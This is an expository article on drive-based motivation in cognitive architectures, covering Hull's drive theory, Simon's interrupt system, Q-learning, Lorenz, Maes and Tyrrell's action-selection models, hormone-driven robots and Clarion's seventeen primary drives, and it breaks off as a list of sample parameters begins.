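# Drive-based motivation in cognitive architectures: how motives trigger goals and guide action

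## What needs, drives, goals and rewards are

A cognitive architecture is a computational model of the fixed parts of a mind (perception, memory, motivation, action) and of how they work together. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that about three hundred exist and surveyed 84 of them. They looked for mechanisms of perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning. They did not require motivation, so a program can count as a model of the mind even if it acts only when someone gives it a task.

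An agent with a drive-based architecture has to find its own tasks. It has several needs, each need produces a drive, and the drives together determine what the agent does next. In some models they do this through an explicit goal, and in others without one. The vocabulary comes from the animal psychology of the first half of the twentieth century. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent needs no list of drives and learns to maximize its total reward, a single number.

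### Three needs in one house

An agent is sitting upstairs in a shared house. It has not eaten since breakfast, and it can hear a friend in the kitchen and faintly smell smoke.

A need is a quantity that the agent must keep near a desired level, called its set point. The agent upstairs has three needs that matter here: energy, contact with others, and safety. A need's deficit is the distance between its present level and its set point. Suppose every set point is 1 and the levels are as follows.

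| Need | Level | Deficit | Drive | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.4 | 0.6 | hunger | leftover rice in the fridge |
| Contact with others | 0.7 | 0.3 | wish for company | the friend in the kitchen |
| Safety | 0.9 | 0.1 | unease | finding the source of the smoke, or leaving |

A deficit is a condition of the agent, and a drive is the internal signal that pushes the agent to do something about it. One can occur without the other. Young and Brown point out in *Drives* that a bodily need may affect growth or health with little or no influence on behaviour. For example, a person can be short of a vitamin for months and feel no urge to eat foods that contain it.

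A motive combines a drive, which has no object of its own, with a specific object, such as hunger with the rice in the fridge. Each motive is a candidate for pursuit, and the agent has three at once. When it adopts one, it has a goal, which is an explicit representation of a state or task, such as "eat the rice". The goal stays in force while the agent gets up, goes downstairs and looks for a clean bowl. Those movements are its actions, and action selection is the process that decides which comes next. For hunger, the chain runs from an energy level of 0.4 to a deficit of 0.6, then to the drive, the motive, the goal of eating the rice, and the first step towards the stairs.

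In *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, Wilson, Helie and Sun separate drives from goals along similar lines. Many drives are active at once, but the agent pursues one goal at a time. Drives are diffuse, largely hard-wired and hard for the agent to inspect, whereas goals are specific and the agent can make new ones. A goal need not start from the agent's own deficits. For example, a housemate can ask it to take the bins out, though something must still make it comply.

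Going down to the kitchen serves all three motives, because the food, the friend and probably the smoke are there, while leaving by the front door serves only safety.

### Hull's theory and its troubles

Robert Woodworth introduced the word "drive" to American psychology in 1918. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), he took it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the energy supply that sets it in motion. Drive in this sense is separate from what directs the motion, and much of the later debate concerns that distinction.

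Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, built a quantitative theory on the idea in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Hull held that an animal learns a response only when reinforcement follows it. This could be circular, since "reinforcement" may just mean whatever makes the animal learn. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hull, Clark L*, he addressed the problem with the drive-reduction hypothesis, which states that an event reinforces a response only if it reduces a drive. A hungry rat learns a maze because the right turns lead to eating, and eating reduces hunger. Since food follows soonest after the last turns, Hull correctly predicted that errors would disappear first near the end of the maze and last near the start.

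Learning was one half of the theory. The other half concerned when an animal uses what it has learned, and here Hull multiplied:

excitatory potential = habit strength × drive

The excitatory potential is the readiness to make a particular response, and it equals habit multiplied by drive. A habit of 0.8 gives a potential of 0.4 when drive is 0.5 and a potential of zero when drive is zero, so a well-trained rat that has just eaten may stay where it is even though it has forgotten nothing. Higher drive also widens the gap between competing responses. If the habits of turning right and left are 0.6 and 0.4, their potentials differ by 0.1 when drive is 0.5 and by 0.2 when drive is 1, so a hungrier rat should solve the maze sooner.

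Drive in this equation is a general energiser, so hunger can power a response that the rat learned when thirsty. The distinctive sensation that comes with each drive guides the animal's choice of response. For example, a rat can learn to turn right when it feels hungry and left when it feels thirsty.

Hull also held that drive does not simply track the deficit. His 1949 postulates, set out in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, describe a drive that rises with hours without food, peaks at about 59 hours and falls to the threshold of responding by about 100, even though the need for food keeps growing. Hull attributed the decline to a second factor, exhaustion from starvation, which multiplies the drive proper.

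Exploration had long been difficult to explain by homeostatic drives, which work to restore a bodily quantity. Woodworth had already counted exploration and plain activity as part of an animal's native equipment. *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (Hebb, 1955) described rats that could reach food by a short, direct path or by a longer, variable one on which they had to search. They very often took the longer path. Harry Harlow, as Young and Brown report, showed that animals explore and manipulate things without any homeostatic drive.

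The human example Hebb discusses at most length is an experiment in which Bexton, Heron and Scott paid students $20 a day, far more than they could earn otherwise, to do nothing and to see, hear and touch very little. The students were in no pain and had food whenever they asked. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then grew steadily more unhappy. A student might ask 15 to 20 times in 30 hours to hear a recorded talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. One student quit to do hard labour for $7 or $8 a day.

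Hebb acknowledged that none of this decisively refutes drive theory. A theorist can add an exploratory drive to the list, and Hebb thought such a drive would explain the isolation results quite well. The difficulty is knowing when to stop adding drives, because a list with a new drive for every awkward observation merely records what animals do.

Sweetness was harder for Hull's theory to explain. Rats prefer a saccharin solution to water and will run a maze or press a bar for it, although saccharin has no food value and passes through the body unchanged. It therefore seems to reinforce behavior without reducing a need. Hull's 1949 postulates allow a possible defense, because they tie reinforcement to a fall in the sensory signal of a need rather than in the need itself, and a sweet taste might quiet that signal for a while. Later work gives some support to the idea that nutrition matters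 for reinforcement. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) found that taste alone produces preference and extra consumption, but that without nutrition it reinforces far less well and, unlike sucrose, does not make animals respond more over time.

That supports the view that nutrition matters to learning. It does not show that a deficit has to come first, and there is evidence against this. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, from a society for research on eating and drinking, describes a 1988 experiment in which rats had unlimited access to a complete diet, so they were never short of food. When they drank a certain flavour, a carbohydrate went directly into their stomachs. They came to prefer that flavour 96% of the time, and the preference lasted through 4 to 40 days of tests without the carbohydrate.

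Giving a rat a larger reward changes its running too quickly for a slowly growing habit to be the cause. Hull accepted this and revised his equation to include the external incentive as well as the internal drive. By 1949 the potential was a product of five terms: drive, habit, the intensity of the signal, the delay before the reward, and an incentive term that rises with the weight of food at a diminishing rate. But because the terms are still multiplied, no incentive, however large, moves an animal whose drive is zero. Hull's only answer was that some other drive might supply the energy.

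Even this did not save the idea that drive energises behaviour in general. According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Summary*, part of a textbook on learning, hunger and thirst each bring out the behaviour suited to them rather than random activity. Hunger also makes an animal work harder for a food only if the animal has had a chance to learn the food's value while hungry. In the shared house, the rice draws the agent downstairs partly because the agent has eaten rice while hungry before.

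Builders of cognitive architectures kept the word "drive" but broadened its meaning. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a strict sense, in which drives are physiological deficits that behaviour must reduce, from a general sense, in which they are internally felt needs of all kinds that are likely to lead to corresponding behaviour. A drive in the general sense need not be bodily, may concern an activity as well as an end state, and may not weaken when the agent acts on it. Clarion, the architecture these researchers work with, therefore has drives for curiosity and fairness as well as for food and water.

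The wider sense of "drive" avoids the classic difficulties, but it gives up the claim that made Hull's theory easy to test. If a drive may or may not fall after the behaviour it explains, almost any result is compatible with it. A modeller can still make a theory testable by fixing the list of drives and their formulas before running the simulation, then seeing whether the model fails on a new task.

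### Ranking and interrupting goals

Hull's equations hardly address how an agent should handle several drives at once. Under his rule, when responses are incompatible, the one with the greatest reaction potential at that moment occurs. This selects a response at every instant, but it doesn't give an agent that is eating a way to stick to its meal, or to leave it at the right time and come back to it.

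*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) replies to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human activity serves many motives at once while computer models of thinking served only one. Simon assumed that the mind is a serial processor, though it serves an organism with many needs. It can work on only a few familiar items, perhaps seven, in a tenth of a second, and most behaviour uses so much of the body that two activities would interfere with each other.

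A queue is the simplest arrangement. A drive evokes a goal, and if the agent is busy the goal waits until the current one ends. For this to work, agents need ways of ending goals, and Simon lists four: the agent succeeds, it gets a result that is good enough, it runs out of time, or it has tried what it knows and failed. A goal may also carry several conditions together. Simon's gentleman wants to satisfy hunger, but in a dinner jacket, with a knife and fork and with beef obtained legally, and there is no need to single out one of these as "the" goal. (In a shared house the rice should be one's own.)

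Queuing works only if the goals together take up a small part of the time available and each drive evokes its goal early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin well before the body's stores run out, to allow for the time it usually takes to find food.

If an agent handles its goals in a queue, a fire that breaks out at the start of a twenty-minute dinner will burn for twenty minutes before the agent responds. Simon concluded that a mind with deadlines needs an interrupt system. Some process must monitor for emergencies almost continuously while the main work goes on, and it must be able to set that work aside, either for good or until the emergency is over. Each drive has a threshold at which its goal becomes urgent and interrupts the main work.

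Drives need different thresholds because a small deficit can need attention sooner than a large one. In the house example, the smell of smoke creates a safety deficit of only 0.1, compared with 0.6 for hunger and 0.3 for company, so safety would come last if the drives were ranked by deficit. But if each drive equals its deficit, and safety becomes urgent at 0.05 and hunger only at 0.8, the faint smell interrupts at once and hunger does not, even though the hunger deficit is six times larger.

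Simon identified three sources of interruption: events in the surroundings that may mean danger, bodily stores that are close to running out, and associations in memory, as when the agent suddenly remembers leaving a pan on the stove. On his account, much of what people call emotion is the working of this interrupt system. Practice reduces interruptions. An unskilled cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one in effect runs a single program that includes both talking and staying upright. Persistent interruptions can do harm because they may keep cutting off the response that would deal with their cause.

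Simon's account is only an outline. It has no rule for setting the thresholds or for handling two needs that cross theirs at the same time. Later architectures had to add these rules.

### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent is in some state at each step. The state is everything the agent can use to choose an action, such as its location and hunger. After the agent acts, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, and learning means improving this rule.

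The agent aims at a large total of reward over the long run and not at the largest next reward. Usually the total gives less weight to what comes later, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a meal worth 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1. The value of a state is the discounted total the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The landing has no food, but it has a high value for a hungry agent because the kitchen is close.

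Q-learning, a method due to Christopher Watkins, learns such values from experience. It keeps an estimate Q for every action in every state: the discounted total to expect after taking that action and choosing the best available actions from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate for the action just taken:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and the estimate from the latest step. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the update closes.

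Let all estimates start at 0, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and let eating pay 10 and end the evening. On the first evening the agent happens to go downstairs and eat. Its estimate for eating in the kitchen becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. The walk downstairs earned no reward and led to a room where all estimates were still zero, so its own estimate stays at 0. On the second evening the walk again pays nothing, but the kitchen now promises 5, and the update is

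0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

After enough evenings, the estimates settle near 10 for eating and 9 for the walk. Value has spread backwards from the meal one step at a time, which is also the order in which Hull expected a rat to learn a maze.

The update doesn't take hunger into account. The agent eats because eating earns a reward of 10, and if every mouthful earned 10 regardless of the agent's condition, it would learn to keep eating when full. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) observe in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that in the standard theory, the model's designer decides in advance, more or less arbitrarily, what counts as reward. Wilson and colleagues make the same point in terms of drives. An action in the real world changes the world's state but doesn't come with a numerical reward, so something inside the agent has to work out how good the change was.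 One answer is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which repairs Hull's idea by defining reward as the reduction of a drive.

### Where the positions part

A trained Q-learner goes to the fridge without representing the goal "eat the rice", because its estimates of future reward are higher for actions that lead there. Simon's theory and the Clarion architecture put an explicit goal between drives and actions. The agent can set that goal aside when it smells smoke and resume it when the smoke turns out to be from burnt toast. A reinforcement learner might do the same if its state included enough of the recent past. The disagreement is therefore over whether goals need a separate layer or whether a rich state and a good policy are enough.

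An agent that can do only one thing at a time must compare its options, so it is hard to avoid putting its drives on a common scale when it chooses. It may still need to keep track of each deficit separately. Suppose it gets one point for each mouthful of food and one for each minute of company. It could score highly by spending its time with a talkative friend while starving, and the score would not show that it was starving. The designer might fix this by making food count for more as energy falls, but the reward would then depend on the energy deficit.

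The reply also raises the question of who sets these quantities. The designer usually chooses the needs, set points and thresholds in a drive-based architecture, whereas animals inherit many of theirs through evolution and learn others. The criticism that reinforcement learning gets its reward from the designer therefore usually applies to drive-based architectures too. In the example of the agent upstairs, someone or something must have settled, before the agent smells anything, that a safety deficit of 0.1 can outrank an energy deficit of 0.6.

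## Drives that choose actions without explicit goals

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, and programmers who build simulated animals have often modelled drives as competing directly for control of the body. At every moment, the strengths of the drives and the animal's perceptions together determine one action, without first producing a goal.

Some bacteria choose between swimming forwards and tumbling into a new random direction. They change how often they tumble according to whether a useful chemical is getting stronger or weaker as they swim. They end up near food, although nothing inside them represents food as a destination. Toby Tyrrell's *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993) describes these bacteria briefly but is mainly about harder cases, such as a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator.

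The argument for doing without goals is that stored plans go out of date quickly in such a place. A plan to walk to a fruit tree works only if the fruit is ripe when the agent arrives and nothing dangerous lies on the way. Planning far ahead is also impractical when there are too many possibilities, and Tyrrell puts the number of states in his fairly simple simulated world at around 10¹⁰⁰. An agent with a stored goal also needs an interrupt system like Simon's, but one that works out its action afresh at every step needs no separate system, because the sight of a predator changes the strengths of its drives and therefore its next action.

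Seth (2007), in *The ecology of action selection*, argues that what an observer calls foraging comes from the interaction of brain, body and surroundings, and that animals do not choose between behaviours as such. If so, a designer who stores "forage" as a goal may be treating an observer's label as part of the animal's mechanism.

### One winner: Lorenz and Tinbergen

Konrad Lorenz pictured each drive as a tank of water with a valve at the bottom. An internal need runs water into the tank through a tap, and an external stimulus, such as the sight of prey, puts a weight on a scale pan that also pulls at the valve. The force on the valve is the strength of the drive:

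force = weight on the pan + k × water level − inhibition

When the valve opens, the animal performs the behaviour and the tank drains. The model explains why an animal may eventually act without a stimulus, since a full enough tank opens the valve by itself. For example, cats that have had no prey for a long time will stalk when nothing is there.

Niko Tinbergen arranged drives in a hierarchy, with broad systems such as reproduction at the top and single acts such as eating at the bottom. Activation flows downwards, but a block at each centre holds it back until the right stimulus appears. In a male stickleback, for example, the sight of a rival in its territory might unblock fighting. Centres on the same level suppress one another, so usually one prevails at each level and the others have no further influence on behaviour.

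Lorenz's tank is flawed because the deficit sets the rate at which water flows in, so the level depends on past deficits as well as the current one. In Tyrrell's first version, each step added 2.2 times the food deficit to the tank for feeding. An animal with a deficit of 0.1 would add 11 to its tank in fifty steps, and one with a deficit of 0.5 would add the same amount in ten. The two would feel equally strong drives, although the second is five times as hungry.

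### Maes's spreading-activation network

In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Pattie Maes (1989) replaced levels with a network of many small modules that select an action by exciting and inhibiting one another. Each module has one competence, such as picking up a board, and lists the conditions it requires, those it should make true and those it should make false. The network also contains what Maes calls goals or motivations, whose strengths vary over time. In a simulated animal, these are drives such as hunger.

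Maes (1991), in *Adaptive Action Selection*, sets out the cycle that picks an action:

1. Each condition that now holds sends activation to the modules that require it.
2. Each drive sends activation to the modules that would satisfy it, in proportion to its strength. Drives that are already satisfied take activation away from modules that would undo this.
3. Modules then act on each other. One that can run passes activation forward to the modules it would make possible, and one that cannot run passes activation back to the modules that could supply what it lacks. Every module also inhibits those that would undo one of its conditions.
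4. A decay rule keeps the overall level of activation within bounds.
5. The most active module runs, provided that all its conditions hold and its activation is above a threshold. Its activation then returns to zero. If no module qualifies, the threshold drops by 10% and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the agent in the shared house is upstairs with a hunger of 0.6. Hunger activates "eat the rice", which cannot run, so activation passes back to "take the rice from the fridge". That cannot run either, so activation passes back to "go downstairs", which can. If each link passes on half the activation, the first wave gives these modules 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. "Go downstairs" has the least activation, but it is the only module whose conditions hold, so it runs once the threshold is low enough. The agent then starts a three-step sequence that it has not stored as a plan.

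The threshold is one of five global settings. A high threshold lets activation spread for longer before anything runs, which makes the agent slower but lets later steps influence its choice. The other four set the weights of the situation, the drives, conflicts and past activation.

### Free-flow hierarchies

The roboticists Rosenblatt and Payton kept the hierarchy but removed the competition inside it. Every drive sends a positive or negative preference to each action it bears on, and the system selects a single action only at the bottom level, where the body can do just one thing. Tyrrell compares this to a prime minister who hears every department's view of every option before deciding. Under Tinbergen's scheme, the prime minister would instead find the department with the most at stake and do whatever suited it best.

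Consider an animal with a cliff just to the north and food to the west.

| Drive | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the cliff | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Get food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the more urgent drive alone determines the action, the animal goes south, directly away from the cliff but no nearer to the food. If the drives' preferences are added together, it goes west, which is nearly as safe and leads to the food.

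Tyrrell's first version simply added up the drives' preferences for each action. Nearly every drive gives some support to walking, whereas only hunger favours eating, so walking always won and the animal never stopped to eat, drink or mate. Addition can also count one need several times. A step west might lead towards food the animal sees, food it remembers and unexplored ground, although a single meal would satisfy its hunger. Tyrrell replaced the sum with a compromise between the sum and the largest single preference. He also added penalties for actions whose benefit is distant or uncertain, so that eating usually beats walking towards food.

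Tyrrell draws some support for free flow from Lorenz's observations of animals in conflict. When a cichlid fish advances into a rival's territory, its tail drives it forward while its pectoral fins scull in reverse, and the fins scull harder the further it goes. The losing drive evidently still reaches the muscles. But this is weak evidence that free flow is useful, because working the tail and fins against each other is not a good compromise between the two drives.

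### Tyrrell's simulated animal

To compare such mechanisms, Tyrrell built a world of 25 × 25 squares for a small male animal with 35 possible actions. The animal lives for at most ten days of 500 steps each. It can see at most three squares away, often inaccurately, and at night it cannot see beyond its own square.

The animal has to divide its time among thirteen problems. It needs food (with separate levels of fat, carbohydrate and protein), water, a tolerable temperature, clean fur and a night's sleep in its den. It has to watch for predators, escape them and stay near cover. Hazards such as cliffs, other animals that might injure it, the edge of the world and the risk of getting lost restrict where it can go. It also has to find, court and mate with females. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life, so staying alive counts only because it allows more matings.

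Tyrrell ran each mechanism for about 1,650 lives in each of four versions of the world, a standard one and three with altered perception, navigation or movement. The "separate drives" mechanism in the table is the simplest. It computes one strength per drive, and the strongest drive alone determines the action.

| Mechanism | Matings per life, standard world | Average over four worlds |
|---|---|---|
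| Free-flow hierarchy, as extended by Tyrrell | 8.09 | 8.31 |
| Separate drives | 6.44 | 6.23 |
| Winner-take-all hierarchy | 6.69 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 2.71 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The winner-take-all hierarchy stands in for Tinbergen's, which was too vague to program. It is the most useful comparison because it has the same lower-level connections and weights as the free-flow hierarchy but lets only one option win at each level. The gap of 2.2 matings is therefore fairly good evidence for free flow in this world, though the gap varies a lot between versions. With altered movement, the free-flow animal scored 13.38 and the winner-take-all animal 7.79, but with altered perception the scores were only 3.61 and 3.48.

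Tyrrell set the numerical values by hand and had designed the extensions to the winning mechanism himself. He regards small differences in score as weak evidence and gives more weight to the faults he could trace to a mechanism's design. Maes's network had two serious faults. "Approach food" receives activation from three eating modules that all pass on the same hunger, so the network should average these inputs. "Explore" receives activation from hunger, thirst and the mating drive, so the network should add them. The network cannot distinguish these cases, and no fixed rule suits both.

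The other fault arises when a module cannot run yet. If no water is at hand, "drink" and "approach water" feed activation to each other in a loop, and the activation grows with every cycle. "Eat" is in no such loop when the animal is standing on food, so an equally hungry and thirsty animal may walk away from food it could eat at once. Maes had reported good results on problems closer to planning, so Tyrrell's finding applies mainly to agents with many competing drives.

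### What the mechanism has to do

Tyrrell drew fourteen requirements from these failures, and the builders of Clarion later took up several of them. These five matter most here:

- The strength of a drive should be in proportion to its present deficit, which Lorenz's tank cannot guarantee.
- The animal should be opportunistic, so a chance that may not come again, such as a receptive mate in the same square, should raise the strength of the matching drive.
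- It should persist with a meal for some time after hunger has stopped being its largest deficit, because switching costs time.
- An urgent drive should be able to interrupt a less urgent one.
- The animal should be able to choose a compromise, an action that is best for all its drives together even if it is not the best for any one of them.

The first two are awkward to combine. If a drive were the sum of deficit and stimulus, a full animal would still approach food. If it were their product, a starving animal with no food in sight would not search. Tyrrell's separate-drives mechanism used, apart from a constant,

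drive = deficit + deficit × stimulus

so that a full animal has no drive to eat, a hungry one searches, and food at hand doubles the drive when the stimulus is at its maximum of 1.

The need for compromise is the most doubtful of the five. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested a simpler controller called Edmund in the same world. Edmund follows a priority list, with fleeing first, mating second and feeding lower down. Only one branch has control at a time, though Edmund rechecks the list after every action. It averaged 9.12 matings per life in the standard world, against 8.09 for Tyrrell's free-flow animal, and also did better in two of the three altered worlds. When Bryson made food scarce, the gap in the standard world widened to 8.17 against 4.77. Edmund needed 26 thresholds, while the free-flow hierarchy had 264 weights.

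This does not quite show that compromise is useless, because Bryson chose six of Edmund's thresholds by trying random values in 4,400 trials, and Tyrrell's hierarchy had no comparable search. The search raised Edmund's score by 25%, which is more than its final lead in the standard world. But if a short list of priorities can do this well, compromise between drives is at most a modest advantage here. Bryson's first attempt only pursued mates and survived for less than half a day on average, but it still scored slightly more than 2, about eight times the average for Maes's network.

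### Dithering between food and water

An agent without persistence can starve even when food is plentiful. Suppose food and water lie ten steps apart, and each step adds 1 to both the hunger and thirst deficits. A bite or a sip reduces the matching deficit by 2 and takes negligible time. The agent always acts to reduce the larger deficit.

| Event | Food deficit | Water deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Start, at the food | 21 | 20 |
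| One bite | 19 | 20 |
| Ten steps to the water | 29 | 30 |
| One sip | 29 | 28 |
| Ten steps to the food | 39 | 38 |
| One bite | 37 | 38 |

Each trip adds 20 to the combined deficit, and the single bite or sip at each stop removes 2. The agent always correctly identifies the larger deficit, but the combined deficit still grows by 18 on every trip. It would have to take ten bites or sips at each stop to break even.

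The simplest repair is a persistence bonus, a fixed amount added to whichever drive has control, so that the agent keeps eating until thirst exceeds hunger by more than the bonus. With a bonus of 4, the agent takes five bites or sips at each stop after the first. These reduce the deficit by 10, which only slows the decline. With a bonus of 10, it takes eleven, which reduce the deficit by 22, enough for the deficits to begin shrinking. The bonus has to suit the distance, since one that works for ten steps may fail for thirty.

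Mutual inhibition adjusts itself better. In Ludlow's circuit, as Tyrrell describes it, the active drive suppresses the other in proportion to its own strength. If the weight of this inhibition is 2, an agent that is eating leaves the food only when its water deficit is more than twice its food deficit. It soon settles into taking exactly as many bites or sips per stop as it needs, which is ten.

Other weights work too, at a price. Let k be the weight and L the smaller deficit when the agent leaves. The trip raises L to L + 10, and the next stop ends when the other deficit has fallen to (L + 10)/k. That value is the new L, so L settles at about

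10 / (k − 1)

which is 10 for a weight of 2 and 50 for a weight of 1.2. With a weight of 1 it never settles, and the agent dithers as before. Weak inhibition does stop the decline eventually, but perhaps only at a level where the animal is already dead.

Eating to satiety also works. If the agent stays at each place until the deficit it relieves there is zero, neither deficit rises above 20 after the first round. The rule is safe only with an override for predators, since otherwise the agent would keep eating during an attack.

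Tyrrell stopped his own animal from dithering by using the formula for drives given above. Suppose the stimulus is 1 at the food and falls to 0 ten steps away. Hunger then counts double at the food, and the agent leaves when its water deficit is more than twice its food deficit, just as it does with an inhibition of 2. Unlike the bonus and the inhibition, this formula needs no memory of which drive has control. The agent does not represent "be full" as a state to reach in any of these repairs.

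### Robots with artificial hormones

An external cue sustains a drive only while the agent can perceive it. In a paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005), Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero used simple artificial hormones to overcome this limitation. Their Lego robots operated in an arena one metre square and had to maintain their energy and temperature by visiting dark patches for food and bright patches for heat. The strongest motivation controlled each robot's behaviour.

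This was adequate for one robot. When two robots shared the arena, a robot could keep consuming one resource until the other deficit killed it, or its competitor could push it off the resource before it had finished. Avila-García and Cañamero added a hormone whose level rose with the risk of death and with the sight of the competitor. The hormone reduced the weight of food and heat cues, so a robot close to death acted on its deficits rather than on whatever was nearby. At intermediate levels, it also switched off the bumpers that normally made the robot back away from obstacles.

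Over 16 runs of about five minutes each, the hormone restored workable cycles of feeding and warming. It also produced behaviour that nobody had explicitly programmed. When a robot detected its competitor, it would leave its resource and drive straight at the other robot. It pushed if it was in no danger of dying and turned away if it was in danger. The controller contained only a number that altered the sensor readings, though an observer might call the behaviour aggression and fear.

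In a second experiment, another robot played a predator that damaged the first by bumping into it, and the damaged robot could recover in a nest. Its sensor pointed forwards and rarely caught the predator, so without a hormone the robot paid too little attention to the danger. The new hormone c rose when the sensor did detect the predator, and then faded slowly, up to a maximum of 100:

new c = 0.98 × old c + 0.25 × predator signal

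perceived damage = actual damage + 0.005 × c

At the maximum, an undamaged robot registers a damage of 0.5. If the predator then disappears, the registered damage falls to 0.25 after 34 steps, or about nine seconds, and to 0.07 after 100 steps. During this time, the drive to recover is stronger than it would be if it reflected the robot's actual condition.

In 16 runs totaling almost two hours, the robot with the hormone kept its needs within safe limits better than the one without. It spent significantly more time seeking the nest and recovering there, and it interrupted feeding and warming significantly more often. Avila-García and Cañamero compare this with the apprehension of prey animals, which stay watchful after a predator has gone. They set the hormone's rates of release and decay by trial and error, so the robot's caution lasts as long as they found useful in that arena. The hormone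 keeps no record of the feeding that the danger interrupted, so once it has faded, the robot returns to the food only if hunger is again its strongest motivation.

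## Drives that set explicit goals: the Clarion architecture

In the Clarion architecture, drives set explicit goals, which can stay in memory while the agent deals with something else. A Clarion agent can therefore keep a record of an interrupted meal, unlike Avila-García and Cañamero's robot. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has developed Clarion with colleagues since the 1990s as a general model of the human mind.

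### Drives below, goals above

Sun holds that human motivation has a lower layer of implicit drives, which are hard to inspect, and an upper layer of explicit goals. In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009), Sun proposes that a comprehensive architecture needs both, and that an agent can create goals from its drives as it meets new situations.

The argument for putting drives beneath goals is that goals alone are too simple to capture human motivation. In *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012) illustrate this shortcoming with ACT-R, a widely used architecture that has explicit goals but no drives. Such a program can pursue the goal "eat the rice" once it has it, but it has no hunger that could produce the goal.

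The main argument for the upper layer is that explicit goals help an agent focus. An agent has to stay with one purpose long enough to get somewhere, but drop it when something more important comes up. A goal ties a sequence of actions together and gives the agent something definite to communicate to other parts of its mind, or to another agent that asks what it is doing. Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, goes further and argues that an agent without goals must act haphazardly or depend on rigid reflexes. That seems too strong, since Tyrrell's simulated animal fed, fled and mated for days without explicit goals. The claim is more plausible for people, who also have to keep appointments and carry out requests.

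Clarion divides the work among four subsystems:

- The motivational subsystem contains the drives and the goals.
- The metacognitive subsystem monitors and regulates the others. It normally chooses the goal, and it produces the reward.
- The action-centred subsystem chooses actions.
- The non-action-centred subsystem stores general knowledge and reasons with it, usually when the action-centred subsystem calls for this.

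Each Clarion subsystem has an explicit level, made of symbols and rules, and an implicit level, made of neural networks. In the motivational subsystem, goals are explicit and drives are implicit.

### Seventeen primary drives

Primary drives are those Sun considers more or less innate. Lynch (2014), in *Motivation, Microdrives and Microgoals in Mockingbird*, lists seventeen. Six are bodily: food, water, sleep, reproduction, avoiding physical danger and avoiding unpleasant stimuli. The other eleven are affiliation and belongingness, dominance and power, recognition and achievement, autonomy, deference, similance (roughly, the wish to be like others), fairness, honour, nurturance, conservation and curiosity. Clarion's builders call these social, although curiosity need not involve other people.

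Sun took the social drives largely from earlier catalogues of human needs, especially those of the psychologists Henry Murray and Steven Reiss. Wilson and colleagues cite Reiss's finding that such drives are largely uncorrelated. This is a good reason to keep the drives separate, since a single drive might explain both power and honour if the people who cared most about one always cared most about the other. But the finding does not show that the list is complete or that every drive on it is basic. Sun leaves out some of Murray's needs, such as aggression and play, because more basic drives probably produce them, and accepts that the evidence fits several similar lists.

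Clarion explains much of personality by differences in how much weight each drive has. In the same situation, someone with a strong drive for power and a weak one for affiliation will tend to adopt different goals from someone with the reverse. For each drive, the desirable level of satisfaction usually lies in the middle, much like a set point.

An agent can also acquire secondary drives, either gradually, through conditioning while it satisfies its primary drives, or at once, through instruction. Lynch planned to use secondary drives in Mockingbird, a program that accompanies a live musician by replaying and altering what the musician has just played. Mockingbird was to have one drive towards musical tension and another towards relaxation, with further pairs for qualities such as dissonance and density.

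Lynch considers secondary drives boundless in number, which brings back the problem of knowing when to stop adding drives. The primary list is less prone to this problem because Sun fixed it in advance, though a modeller still decides which of the seventeen drives matter in a given simulation.

### How strong a drive is

Clarion's basic formula for a drive is

drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

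The stimulus measures how relevant the present situation is to the drive, and can depend on memory and the current goal as well as the senses. The deficit can be a bodily shortage or, for a social drive, a lasting sensitivity to a certain need. The baseline is the strength that remains when the stimulus or the deficit is zero. Wilson (2012) explains in *Intermediate MS & MCS Setup*, a guide to the Clarion software, that the gain combines three settings. One applies to a single drive and the other two apply more broadly, so a modeller can strengthen an agent's drive for food alone or its motivation in general.

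Because the formula multiplies stimulus by deficit, a need raises a drive above its baseline only when something in the situation is relevant to it. In a sample printout in Wilson's guide, the agent's deficits for affiliation and autonomy are both about 0.50, but the situation offers a full stimulus of 1 for autonomy and none for affiliation. With all gains at 1 and baselines at 0, the autonomy drive is 0.50 and the affiliation drive is 0.

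This makes the agent opportunistic, but a starving agent with no food in sight would not search, which is why Tyrrell added the deficit on its own. An earlier tutorial by Wilson and colleagues gives a variant that solves it with a maximum:

drive strength = gain × max(constant × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

For food the constant is 0.30, so the agent always feels at least 30% of its deficit before the gain is applied. Only cues with a stimulus above 0.30 increase hunger. An empty biscuit tin with a stimulus of 0.2, for example, leaves it unchanged.

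Wilson and colleagues give sample parameters for several drives, including these three:

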